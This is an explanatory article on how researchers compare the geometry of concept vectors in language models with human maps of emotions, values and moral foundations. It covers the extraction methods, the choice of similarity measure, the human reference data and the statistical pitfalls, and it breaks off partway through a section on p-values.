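# How reliable are claims that AI concept geometry matches human concepts?

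## What it means for two systems to share a concept geometry

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn to predict text. In the process they develop internal numerical codes for what the text is about, which researchers can read. Several groups now report that the codes for emotions, values and social concepts have much the same arrangement that psychologists find in people, with joy near delight and power far from benevolence. For example, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 organizes emotion concepts in a way "consistent with human psychological studies". To say what must hold in the model and in people for that to be true, we need to know what the arrangement is and how to compare it across two systems that have no parts in common.

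### Activations, concept vectors and similarity matrices

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, often thousands, called the *activation* for that piece of text at that layer. The list can be treated as a point in a space, just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of graph paper. A list of four thousand numbers gives a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, where distances and angles work as they do on paper.

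A *concept vector* is a direction in this space that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as fear. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion. They averaged the activations over all the stories for that emotion, then subtracted the average across emotions. For fear, this left whatever set the fear stories apart from the rest. A method like this yields a direction whether or not the model uses it.

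To compare two concept vectors, researchers usually look at the angle between them. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Take u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, the products of their entries add up to 0.6, and so the cosine is 0.6.

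A *similarity matrix* is a table that gives this number for every pair in a list of concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues used 171 emotion words, which make 14,535 pairs. Many researchers prefer a dissimilarity matrix, whose entries are often 1 minus the similarity, so vectors that point the same way get 0 and opposite vectors get 2. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe such a matrix as showing which distinctions a code preserves and which it leaves out. *Concept geometry* is the pattern of similarities and distances in the matrix. It does not include the vectors' absolute directions or which of the model's units carry them.

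### Comparing systems that have no parts in common

It is hard to compare a brain with a model part by part, checking whether matching parts respond alike, because nobody has a list of which units in the model correspond to which patches of cortex. A brain scanner measures activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, while a layer of a model has its own number of units in no meaningful order. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that working out a correspondence can be difficult and generally requires a separate set of data. The same problem arises when comparing two people's brains, or two artificial networks of different sizes. It is usually worse for claims about emotions and values, because the human data tend to be questionnaire ratings, which include no neurons to match with a model's units.

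Even within a single network, individual units don't provide a fixed frame of reference. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) point out in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that one can rotate the activation space at one layer and cancel the effect by rotating the weights of the next, leaving the network's computation unchanged. A quarter turn takes the vectors in the example above from (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), which changes every entry but leaves the cosine at 0.6.

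Psychologists had long before faced a version of this problem when they asked how a mental representation can resemble the thing it stands for. Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed in 1970 that the relations among representations resemble the relations among the things they stand for. A person's representation of a square should be more closely related to their representation of a rectangle than to their representation of a flash of green light, but it need not itself be square. They called this match between two sets of relations a *second-order isomorphism*, whereas a first-order match would be between the things themselves. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) traces the present method to this idea and to multidimensional scaling, a technique that turns a table of judged similarities into a map.

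*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) turned the idea into a working tool for neuroscience. In the method, known as RSA, the experimenter presents the same set of items, such as photographs of objects, to both systems. For each system, the experimenter records a pattern of activity for every item and computes the dissimilarity of every pair of patterns. This produces two matrices with the same rows and columns, even when the systems are very different, and the correlation between corresponding entries gives the score. The paper demonstrated the method by relating scans of two brain regions, the early visual cortex and an area associated with faces, to computational models of widely varying complexity.

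In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021) describe the distance matrix as a summary that abstracts from the roles of individual neurons, so researchers can compare matrices between animals, or between a cortical area and a layer of a neural network. Either matrix can also come from data other than recorded activity. Kriegeskorte and Kievit include people's similarity judgments, confusions between items and reaction times among the data that RSA can compare with a brain or a model. This lets researchers compare a language model's vectors with responses to a psychologist's questionnaire.

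### Four emotions worked through

As an invented example, suppose people rate four emotions for pleasantness and intensity, and the average ratings, in that order, are joy (2, 1), calm (2, −1), fear (−2, 1) and sadness (−2, −1). These ratings place the emotions at the corners of a rectangle. Joy and fear differ by 4 in pleasantness and have the same intensity, so the distance between them is 4. Joy and sadness differ by 4 in pleasantness and 2 in intensity, so they are √(4² + 2²), or about 4.47, apart. Suppose also that a researcher has extracted a concept vector for each emotion from a model and calculated 1 minus the cosine for each pair.

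| Pair | Human distance | Human rank | Model dissimilarity | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joy–calm | 2.00 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| fear–sadness | 2.00 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| joy–fear | 4.00 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 3 |
| calm–sadness | 4.00 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4 |
| calm–fear | 4.47 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 5 |
| joy–sadness | 4.47 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 6 |

The human distances and the model's dissimilarities are in different units, and we have no reason to expect them to rise in exact proportion to each other. Kriegeskorte and Kievit explain that when researchers cannot assume a straight-line relationship, they often use Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the pairs from most alike to least alike. Tied pairs share the average of the ranks they occupy, which is why some ranks in the table include halves.

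The average rank in both columns is 3.5. Subtracting it from each rank gives −2, −2, 0, 0, 2, 2 for the humans and −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 for the model, with the pairs in the same order. The products of corresponding numbers add up to 16, and the squares add up to 16 for the humans and 17.5 for the model. The correlation is therefore 16 / √(16 × 17.5), or about 0.96. The model never reverses the human order of two pairs, and the correlation is below 1 only because the human distances contain ties and the model's do not.

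### Three structures from psychology

In place of the invented rectangle, the published studies use structures that psychologists worked out on people, and three of them recur.

Emotion researchers commonly describe feelings by *valence* (how pleasant they are) and *arousal* (how intense they are). Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, argued that emotion concepts lie on a circle around these two axes, running from pleasure through excitement, arousal and distress to displeasure, and back through depression, sleepiness and relaxation. In one of Russell's tests, 36 students arranged eight emotion words around a circle so that similar feelings sat close together. Russell then correlated the distances in each student's arrangement with those the theory predicts, which is essentially the same method as RSA. The median correlation was 0.80. Ten students reproduced the predicted order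 exactly, but the lowest correlation was 0.19, so the circle fits some people much less well than it fits the group as a whole.

The *Schwartz circle* arranges values in a circle, as Russell's does emotions. *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) describes the original version of Shalom Schwartz's theory, in which 57 specific values fall into ten types around a circle with two axes. One axis runs from openness to change to conservation, the other from self-enhancement to self-transcendence. Achievement sits beside power, because both serve the self, and across from benevolence, which serves others. Schwartz (2022) calls conflicts between particular values, such as power against universalism or tradition against hedonism, near-universal. *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues,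 later divided the same circle into 19 values.

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tests language models against a list of 20 values. It turns the circle of values into a matrix by spacing them 18 degrees apart and using the cosine of the angle between two values as their predicted similarity. Neighbours get 0.95, values a quarter of the circle apart get 0, and opposites get −1. The even spacing is a convenient way to turn an order of values into exact numbers.

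Psychologists derived the circle mainly from ratings of how important each value is to a person, so two values lie close together when people who prize one tend to prize the other. These ratings don't directly measure similarity of meaning. Coelho and colleagues suggest that a doctor might see wealth and helpfulness as going together while knowing that the two motives often conflict. They therefore asked about meaning directly in seven studies with 1,086 participants in Britain and Brazil, and the resulting maps were broadly similar to Schwartz's.

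*Moral foundations* theory divides morality into domains. The revised version that Abootorabi and colleagues use has six: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Care and equality form the *individualizing* group, which concerns the treatment of individuals. The other four form the *binding* group, which concerns what holds a community together. The theory specifies no circle and no opposing pairs, so a geometric test can check only whether the seven pairs of foundations within a group lie closer together than the eight pairs that span the two groups. A model could pass that test and still have the details within each group quite wrong.

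### Four claims of rising strength

A high correlation is compatible with both weak and strong claims about shared geometry, so it is easy to establish a weak claim and mistake it for a strong one.

The most modest claim is that the scores correlate. It describes only one set of numbers, obtained with particular words and texts, one layer of one model, and one human table. In the four-emotion example the claim is true, and no discovery about minds or models would make it false.

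Saying that the model and people share a relational structure is a stronger claim. It means that the model has the same arrangement as people across the whole domain, in the detail that the theory describes. If so, new emotion words should fall where that arrangement predicts, and the pattern should remain when researchers extract the vectors in a different way. The sentence from Sofroniew and colleagues about human psychological studies makes this kind of claim, and a good score alone is not enough to establish it. Suppose the invented model did not represent arousal at all, and gave a dissimilarity of 0.3 to the two pairs that share a valence and 1.0 to the other four. Its rank correlation with the human distances would still be about 0.87, so someone who saw only that number might well conclude that the model had both of Russell's axes when it had only valence.

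A still stronger claim is that the concepts are the same, so that what the model has under "fear" is what people have under "fear". Shepard and Chipman set aside whether an inner item resembles the thing it stands for and studied only the relations among items. This approach is convenient, but a method built on it cannot show that the items themselves match. The score in the example would still be 0.96 if the model's vectors for joy and sadness changed places and those for calm and fear did too. In *The topology of representational geometry*, Brown and Farivar (2025) consider the strongest criticism of RSA to be that two systems with highly similar matrices may compute in fundamentally different ways.

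Some philosophers think a concept is its place in a web of relations, and on that view a rich enough match of relations would be a match of concepts. But the web they mean includes what people infer from the fact that someone is afraid, what they count as evidence of it and what they do about it. Pairwise similarities among emotion words cover only a small part of that web. Nor does a similarity matrix show that the model *represents* fear. Van den Bosch and colleagues observe that one can compare two sets of activity patterns whether or not either set represents anything in a meaningful way; representing would imply that the system uses the patterns for some computation, or at least that they carry information about the items.

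The strongest claim is that the model understands, feels or values as people do. The human map is the wrong kind of evidence for the part about feeling. Russell tested people's conception of emotion separately from the emotions they were having at the time. The students who arranged words around a circle were drawing on what they knew about emotions, and a student in a flat mood could do the task as well as an elated one. Even a model that matched their arrangements perfectly would only match what people know about emotion. Claims about values have much the same problem, since a person can know that power and benevolence conflict without caring about either. Sofroniew and colleagues explicitly say that their results do not imply that the model has any subjective experience of emotions. They do claim that the emotion vectors influence what the model does, but their evidence for this comes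 from *steering*, in which they add a concept vector to the model's activations and observe how its output changes.

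## How the model's map and the human map are made

Computing a similarity matrix from concept vectors is simple. The matrix is mostly shaped by earlier decisions about how to extract a vector for a concept such as "fear" from a model and what to use as the human table. Competent researchers make these decisions differently, and some of the differences are big enough to make two concepts that look similar under one method look opposed under another.

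### Four ways to get a concept out of a model

The main studies of emotion use a difference of means. Sofroniew and colleagues computed theirs from 205,200 stories, 12 on each of 100 topics for every emotion. They took the activations from the model's *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. In each story, they skipped the first 49 tokens (words or pieces of words), because the emotion might not be apparent yet, and averaged the activations over the rest.

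Some of the resulting vectors responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the directions along which its activations varied most. They took enough of these directions to account for half the variance in the neutral text and removed the components along them from every emotion vector. They report that their qualitative findings also hold without this step.

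Researchers can also get a concept vector by training a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts that the concept is present if the total is high enough. They train it on texts with and without the concept, then use its list of weights as the concept vector. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, did this for six moral foundations in small open models. The paper used an older list of foundations, which has liberty and a single fairness foundation in place of equality and proportionality. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, and probes for every foundation reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, though on very small test sets.

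A probe can be highly accurate without identifying a unique direction, because a probe with 2,049 adjustable numbers can separate 64 sentences in many ways. Reblitz-Richardson therefore retrained each probe 200 times on random resamples of the pairs. The new directions had an average cosine with the original of about 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers, and nearly always above 0.80 in the later layers. A cosine of 0.80 is an angle of about 37 degrees, so a direction that barely reaches 0.80 is still rough. Sofroniew and colleagues found a more serious problem with a probe for 15 emotions in dialogue. It identified the right emotion 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, and the researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

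Even with unlimited data, a probe and a difference of means can give different vectors. The difference of means describes how activations change when the concept is present, whereas the probe's weights describe how to detect the concept while ignoring everything else. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) illustrate this with the concepts "cat" and "happy" in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* With invented numbers, suppose a model adds (1, 0) to its activation for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy", which gives a cosine of 0.6. A cat probe that is unaffected by "happy" must be at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), so its weights could be (0.8, −0.6). A happy probe that is unaffected by "cat" could have weights (0, 1). Both probes work perfectly, but the cosine between them is −0.6, so the two concepts appear similar by one method and opposed by the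 other.

Probe weights and mean differences are different kinds of object, but researchers often overlook this because a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that people routinely compare the two by cosine as if they were the same kind of object. They respond in opposite ways to a change of units. Stretching an axis of the activation space tenfold makes mean differences grow tenfold along it, while a probe's weight on that axis must shrink to a tenth to give the same predictions. The two methods can give quite different results on real data. Reblitz-Richardson's six foundations have an average cosine of 0.41 by mean difference and 0.22 by probe weights.

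A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then look for dictionary entries that become active on text about the concept they want. The method is attractive because nobody has to decide in advance which concepts to look for. However, different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations. Yao and colleagues point out that preferring to use few entries at a time rules out some dictionaries but generally leaves more than one. Abootorabi and colleagues got value vectors in several ways, including from sparse-autoencoder features, from mean differences, and from vectors that an optimizer had tuned to change the model's answers. Different methods gave quite different value maps for the same model.

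The last approach uses a psychologist's questionnaire instead of the model's activations. The researcher asks the model how pleasant "fear" is from 1 to 9, or how similar fear and anger are, and builds the table from the answers. Unlike the other methods, this gives the model the same task as the person. However, the answers may depend on the wording of the question and on the model's training to act as an assistant, and without further work they are not evidence about the geometry of its activations.

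### Texts, layers and tokens

A vector extracted from a model using a set of texts depends on both the model and the texts. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) extracted emotion vectors from two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories written by each. Gemma's stories gave a cleaner valence axis in both models, so the quality of the map depended partly on which model wrote the stories. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the Anthropic procedure on a different model with 205,200 new stories, again written by Claude. Hollowell describes the result as a property of how that model represents "Claude-rendered emotion". The model might arrange the emotions in diaries or court records differently.

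Researchers also choose which concepts to include, and this choice is easy to miss. In Hollowell's replication, one of the model's main axes lined up with human ratings of arousal only when the analysis included all 171 emotions, and only in late layers, so Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated.

The choice of layer matters because a model processes text in stages. Sofroniew and colleagues compared statements that a person was feeling an emotion with statements that the person was not. In early layers, the vector for the emotion was about equally active at the emotion word in both cases. By the late layers, its activity had dropped to nearly zero for the negated statement. The model apparently registers the word's presence in early layers and the sentence's meaning in later ones.

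The Claude study used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and found much the same arrangement from the early-middle layers to the late ones. In other models, the choice of layer matters more. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* reports that in Apertus-8B the correlation between the main axis and human valence ratings is close to zero through the first half of the network, then climbs above 0.60 by layer 21, at about 63% of the depth. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), which averages about 50 short paragraphs for each of nine emotions, had to search the layers of Qwen3-8B and settled on block 31, well past the middle. A comparison at the halfway point could have found a strong valence axis in Claude and none in Apertus-8B, even though the two models end up representing valence in similar ways.

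Researchers also have to choose which tokens to use. Reblitz-Richardson averaged over whole sentences, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over the later part of each story. An average over many tokens can pick up punctuation, tense and other features of the writing. Hollowell checked which token each of the 171 finished vectors responded to most strongly, and at least 52% peaked on structural tokens, which carry no concept. Even when a document contained the emotion word itself, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. The vectors may still be useful, since a model may well gather the meaning of a passage at a full stop, but these results make it harder to be sure that a vector labelled "fear" contains only fear.

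### What subtracting an average does

A mean-difference vector depends on the neutral text being subtracted, and the choice of that text can decide whether concepts look related. Reblitz-Richardson shows this with six concepts unrelated to morality: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. When each concept had its own matched neutral sentences, the average cosine between the six probe directions was 0.013, which is practically unrelated. When all six shared one pool of 40 neutral statements, it rose to 0.53, because subtracting the same text gives every vector a common component that makes them point partly the same way. The moral foundations, with matched neutral sentences, averaged 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as a sign that the model links the foundations to one another, though it might also reflect that moral sentences are emotionally charged.

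*Centring* subtracts the average of the concept vectors themselves, as Sofroniew and colleagues do for emotions and Abootorabi and colleagues do for values. It removes whatever the concepts have in common. To see the effect, take six vectors of length 1 in which every pair has a cosine of 0.26, roughly the moral case. Call their average m. Each vector's dot product with m is

(1 + 5 × 0.26) / 6 ≈ 0.383

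and the squared length of m is the same number. Subtracting m from two of the vectors changes their dot product from 0.26 to 0.26 − 0.383 = −0.123. Each vector's squared length falls from 1 to 1 − 0.383 = 0.617. The new cosine is −0.123 / 0.617, or −0.2.

Centring changes the cosines between the six concepts from positive to −0.2. The result would have been the same even if the original cosines had been 0.9, because centred vectors must add up to zero. For k vectors of equal length and equal cosines, the result is always −1/(k − 1). With 171 emotions, this value is only about −0.006, so the effect matters less for a long list, but centring still removes the component the vectors share.

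Whether to centre the vectors depends on the question. Centring removes the evidence for something like a general sense of morality in a model, but it helps show how the foundations differ from each other, which a large shared part would obscure. A centred cosine can't be read like a raw one, though. When Sofroniew and colleagues report a negative cosine between joy and sadness, it means that the two lie on opposite sides of the average emotion on their list. A list with more unpleasant emotions would have a different average and give different cosines. Centring can also change which pairs are most alike, because it removes more from vectors that contain more of the shared part. This can change a rank correlation, which is calculated from the order of the pairs.

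### Why cosine has no special status

For many models, nothing in training makes cosine the right measure of similarity. A simple example is a recommender system that learns a vector for each user and each film, and predicts a user's interest in a film from the dot product of their vectors. If two films have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine is 0. Dividing the second entry of every film vector by 10 and multiplying the second entry of every user vector by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But the two film vectors become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and their cosine rises to 0.98.

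Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that one common way of training such systems leaves this scaling arbitrary. In an extreme case, an allowed rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. Another common training method, which penalizes large entries in each set of vectors separately, does fix the scaling, but the resulting cosines still may not track similarity of meaning. The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems but do not show this.

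In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) make a closely related argument about language models. To predict the next word, a model turns the text so far into a vector and takes its dot product with a stored vector for each word in the vocabulary. Stretching and shearing all the word vectors changes the angles between them, but a compensating change to the text vectors keeps every prediction the same. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't determine those angles.

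They propose to choose the measure on other grounds. Some pairs of concepts can vary freely: a word can be English or French and also refer to a man or a woman, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" do. Park and colleagues require that such concepts stand at right angles, and call a measure that achieves this a *causal inner product*. (An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors into a single number, from which lengths and angles follow; the ordinary dot product is one.) Assuming also that one such concept tells us nothing about the other when we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, they arrive at

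⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, a table of how their entries vary together across the vocabulary. In effect this stretches the space until the vocabulary spreads equally in all directions, an operation known as *whitening*. The requirement does not single out this formula. It leaves as many free numbers as the space has dimensions, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing them.

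Their experiments with 27 concepts show that the choice of measure matters more in some models than in others. In LLaMA-2, ordinary cosine puts most of the freely varying concepts nearly at right angles, perhaps because of how training started or what it implicitly favours. It still makes mistakes, such as relating the difference between common and rare words to many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, ordinary cosine fails to capture the meanings, while the causal inner product still works. A similarity matrix from Gemma-2B's word vectors would therefore look very different depending on the measure, and testing only LLaMA-2 would have given little warning of this.

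Critics also doubt the replacement. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Park's group, extended the approach to more than 900 concepts in a hierarchy, such as kinds of animal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reran its analysis on emotion words and found that the words for joy were spread around zero on the sadness axis. After whitening, joy looked unrelated to sadness, though one would expect them to look like opposites. Nonsense categories that put toasters with penguins produced the same right angles, and so did random, untrained word vectors. This is partly because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In 2,048 dimensions, their cosines average 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Right angles after whitening are therefore weak evidence that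 a model has learned anything.

Ordinary cosine puts joy opposite sadness. Treating it as the better measure for emotions for that reason would be circular in a study of whether the model's map matches the human one, because it would mean choosing the measure that gives the expected answer.

Later work has not settled on a measure. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) both use the causal inner product. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a different measure for activations, arguing that the causal inner product applies only to the fixed vectors of output words. This limitation matters for claims about emotions and values because they mostly rest on activations in intermediate layers, which Park and colleagues explicitly leave to future work.

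Yao and colleagues point out that the cosine between two vectors stays the same when the space is rotated or enlarged evenly, but can change when the space is stretched more in one direction than another. Inside the model's attention mechanism, which compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors, uneven stretching can leave the model's output unchanged, so the model's computation does not determine the cosines between keys. This stretching does not affect the residual stream, where researchers usually extract concept vectors, so it is no reason to reject cosines there. Those cosines might still be an accident of one training run. Yao and colleagues argue that researchers should show that the geometry is stable across runs before attributing it to anything more general, which they say researchers rarely do.

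### What stands in for people

The human table has just as many versions. Researchers use at least six kinds of reference, and they record different things.

| Reference | What people do | What ends up in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Word ratings | Score each word on scales such as pleasantness | Positions on scales that the researcher chose |
| Similarity judgments | Judge how alike items are, or pick the odd one out | Perceived likeness, in that task and among those items |
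| Free associations | Write the first words that a cue brings to mind | What comes to mind, including stock phrases |
| Labelled text | Mark which passages express a concept | How readers apply the label |
| Brain recordings | Look at or read the items during a scan | Activity in the tissue, whatever its cause |
| A theorist's diagram | Nothing | The theorist's summary of earlier findings |

Similarity judgments come closest to what the claim needs, because people judge the relations between concepts directly. Word ratings are easier to collect, and psychologists have published them for many words, but they capture only the distinctions that the scales measure. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and intense, so ratings of valence and arousal put them close together, although people readily tell them apart. A model that separated them properly would match those ratings less well. Published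 ratings may also omit many of the concepts being studied. Sofroniew and colleagues could compare only 45 of their 171 emotions with human ratings, because the human study they used did not include the others.

Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, describes a trade-off between ways of asking people about their concepts in words. Definitions let people explain how the parts of a concept fit together, but such data are expensive and scarce. Free associations and feature lists exist for thousands of words but lose that structure. Durstewitz's own method also complicates comparisons between people and language models, because it turns people's responses into vectors with a sentence encoder, which is itself a language model tuned on similarity judgments. If a human table made this way resembles another model's table, some of the resemblance may come from the encoder.

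Labelled text shows which passages readers would call loyal or fearful, but not how they think loyalty relates to fear. Researchers often use it to compute the vectors that make up the model's map. About 25,500 of the nearly 26,000 examples that Abootorabi and colleagues used came from Touché, a collection of arguments that annotators had labelled with values. Sometimes the labels come from a model instead of people. Claude generated Reblitz-Richardson's moral sentences from handwritten examples, and a language model helped to filter them. The resulting vectors describe how one model separates sentences that another model produced as examples of care from those it produced as neutral.

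Brain recordings only partly measure people's concepts. A scan made while someone reads the word "fear" also reflects the word's appearance, the person's attention and the effort of the task. To isolate the concept, researchers have to choose a brain region and find a way to remove these other influences, which raises much the same problems as choosing a layer in a model and subtracting neutral text.

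Abootorabi and colleagues treat their formula for the Schwartz circle, a theorist's diagram of human values, as ground truth. The order of the values is based on survey data, but the similarities in the table are calculated from the formula, not measured in people. The twentieth value, an "objectivity" version of universalism, was added later to Schwartz's 19, which changed the spacing from about 19 degrees to 18 and therefore every similarity in the table. A model that matches this table matches the theory, and whether it also matches people's concepts depends on how well the theory describes them.

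### How well one person predicts the others

Even a perfect account of human concepts could not predict every human answer, because people disagree. The *noise ceiling* is an estimate of the best score any model could get.

The THINGS dataset, for example, contains photographs of 1,854 objects and about 4.7 million judgments in which people saw three of the pictures and chose the odd one out. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) uses these data mainly to test whether the best-fitting model is the right one, but it also explains how to calculate the ceiling. Thirty people judged the same 1,000 sets of three pictures. The calculation compares each person's answer for each set with the most common answer among the other 29. The two match 67.8% of the time on average, which is the ceiling. A random guess would match a third of the time, so a model that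 predicts 60% of the answers has gone 77% of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

Some of this disagreement would occur even if everyone had identical concepts. Avitan and Golan assume that people choose with some randomness, and that the chance of picking an item as the odd one out depends on how similar the other two are. Writing s for similarity and T for the amount of randomness,

P(cat is the odd one out) = e^(s(dog, wolf)/T) / [e^(s(dog, wolf)/T) + e^(s(dog, cat)/T) + e^(s(wolf, cat)/T)]

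Suppose the similarities are 2 for dog and wolf, 1 for dog and cat, and 0 for wolf and cat, and T is 1. People will then choose the cat about 67% of the time, the wolf 24% and the dog 9%. Thirty people who all had these similarities in mind would disagree about as much as the real participants did. The ceiling alone cannot separate this randomness in each person's choices from real differences in what people think. To do that, researchers would have to give the same people the same triplets more than once.

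A ceiling applies to one task and one kind of answer. There is no reason to expect the same 67.8% ceiling for emotions or values, since people may disagree about those more than about pictures of dogs. The ceiling also rises when the target is an average over many people, because individual quirks partly cancel out. The Schwartz formula has no individual answers from which to calculate a ceiling, so nobody can tell whether a correlation of 0.5, for instance, is poor or close to the best a typical person would achieve.

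### Whose concepts

Averaging makes the human table more stable by treating differences between people as noise, but some of those differences are real. Durstewitz reviews evidence that people disagree about what defines a concept and which things fall under it, and are largely unaware that they disagree. Marti and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked people for similarity ratings and judgments about features, then estimated how many distinct versions of each concept existed in the population. They found at least ten to thirty for common nouns. Participants tended to assume, wrongly, that other people shared their version. "Fairness" probably has at least as many versions as "penguin". The average of many versions may be a concept that nobody holds, so a model that is close to the average person may not be close to any actual person.

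Cultural differences are better mapped for emotion than for most subjects. In *Emotion Semantics Show Both Cultural Variation and Universal Structure*, Jackson and colleagues (2019) studied which emotion concepts share a word in 2,474 languages, assuming that languages use one word for ideas their speakers find related. Every language family separated emotions mainly by valence and by how much they activate the body (arousal). The networks otherwise varied considerably, with more similarity between geographically close families. This is evidence about vocabularies that developed over centuries, and only indirect evidence about how present-day speakers think. But if it is roughly right, a model could match the valence and arousal part of the emotion map without matching any particular culture. Matching the finer arrangement would be more impressive, but that arrangement varies between cultures,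 so there is no single human version to compare a model with.

Morality shows a similar pattern. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari and colleagues (2023) used data from 25 populations to develop the revised list of six moral foundations. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and describes the societies that supply most participants in psychology.) The relations they found among the foundations differed between populations, with purity more central outside WEIRD societies. A model that put purity at the edge of its moral map might therefore match American data well and data from elsewhere badly.

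## How the two maps are scored, and what counts as chance

Researchers usually reduce the comparison between a model's map and a human map to one number. Three kinds of score are common in this literature, and they can give conflicting results for the same two maps. All three can also be high by chance, so a score means little until we know what unrelated maps would score.

### What each score keeps

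RSA, in its usual form, is the rank correlation that gave 0.96 in the four-emotion example:

RSA = corr(rank(model dissimilarities), rank(human dissimilarities))

The score doesn't depend on the sizes of the gaps, so a model that barely separates fear from anger can score the same as one that separates them clearly, provided they are the closest pair in both. The score also counts every pair equally. Of the 14,535 pairs among 171 emotions, at most 171 join an emotion to its nearest neighbour, so the score hardly changes if joy is nearest to some other pleasant emotion instead of delight.

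Ties also affect the score. The Schwartz circle gives its 190 pairs of values only ten different similarities, because similarity depends only on how many steps apart two values are on the circle. The ordinary rank correlation adjusts for ties in a way that favours maps with many of them. Schütt and colleagues recommend a variant called ρa, which makes no such adjustment and always divides by the spread that untied ranks would have. In the four-emotion example, that spread is 17.5, so the full model's score falls from 0.96 to 16/17.5, or 0.91. The score of the model with valence but no arousal falls much more, from 0.87 to 12/17.5, or 0.69.

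*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) starts from similarities. The researcher subtracts the average vector from each map and fills a table with the dot product of every pair of items. If K is one system's table and L the other's,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over every cell. This is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. Rotating either space or enlarging it evenly leaves the score unchanged, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out, but stretching it in one direction does not. CKA keeps magnitudes, so a few items with very long vectors can dominate it. Its sums also include the diagonal of each table, which holds the similarity of each item with itself, and this will turn out to matter a good deal.

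The main emotion studies look at one axis at a time. *Principal component analysis* finds the direction p along which the concept vectors spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. Each concept i gets a coordinate on the chosen component, and the score is the correlation of those coordinates with the human ratings h:

cᵢ = (vᵢ − v̄) · p,  r = corr(c, h)

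where v̄ is the average concept vector. This drops everything about the map except its shadow on one line. A model could score well on valence while putting anger and fear in the same place, or while having several other strong axes that people lack.

The sign of a component is arbitrary, so researchers can flip it to make the correlation positive. When two lists are unrelated, this raises the average correlation from zero to about 0.12 for 45 words and about 0.38 for six. The components also depend on which words are in the list, which is why arousal matched the second component in Hollowell's replication only when the analysis included all 171 emotions.

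### Twenty values make 190 pairs

An ordinary p-value for a correlation is the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong from n independent observations of two unrelated variables. Abootorabi and colleagues calculated theirs with n = 190, the number of pairs among 20 values. They report that one model's raw activations correlate with the Schwartz circle at 0.22, with p = 0.002. With n = 20, the same correlation would give a p-value of about 0.35.

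The 190 pairs are not independent, because each value belongs to 19 of them and moving its vector changes all 19. A formula that assumes independence can therefore give a p-value that is far too small. Suppose that in each of two unrelated maps, one value is equally far from the other 19, and those 19 are all equally close together. If the outlier is the same value in both maps, the correlation is exactly 1 and the formula gives a p-value of practically zero. But the two outliers had a 1 in 20 chance of coinciding, so the correct p-value is 0.05.

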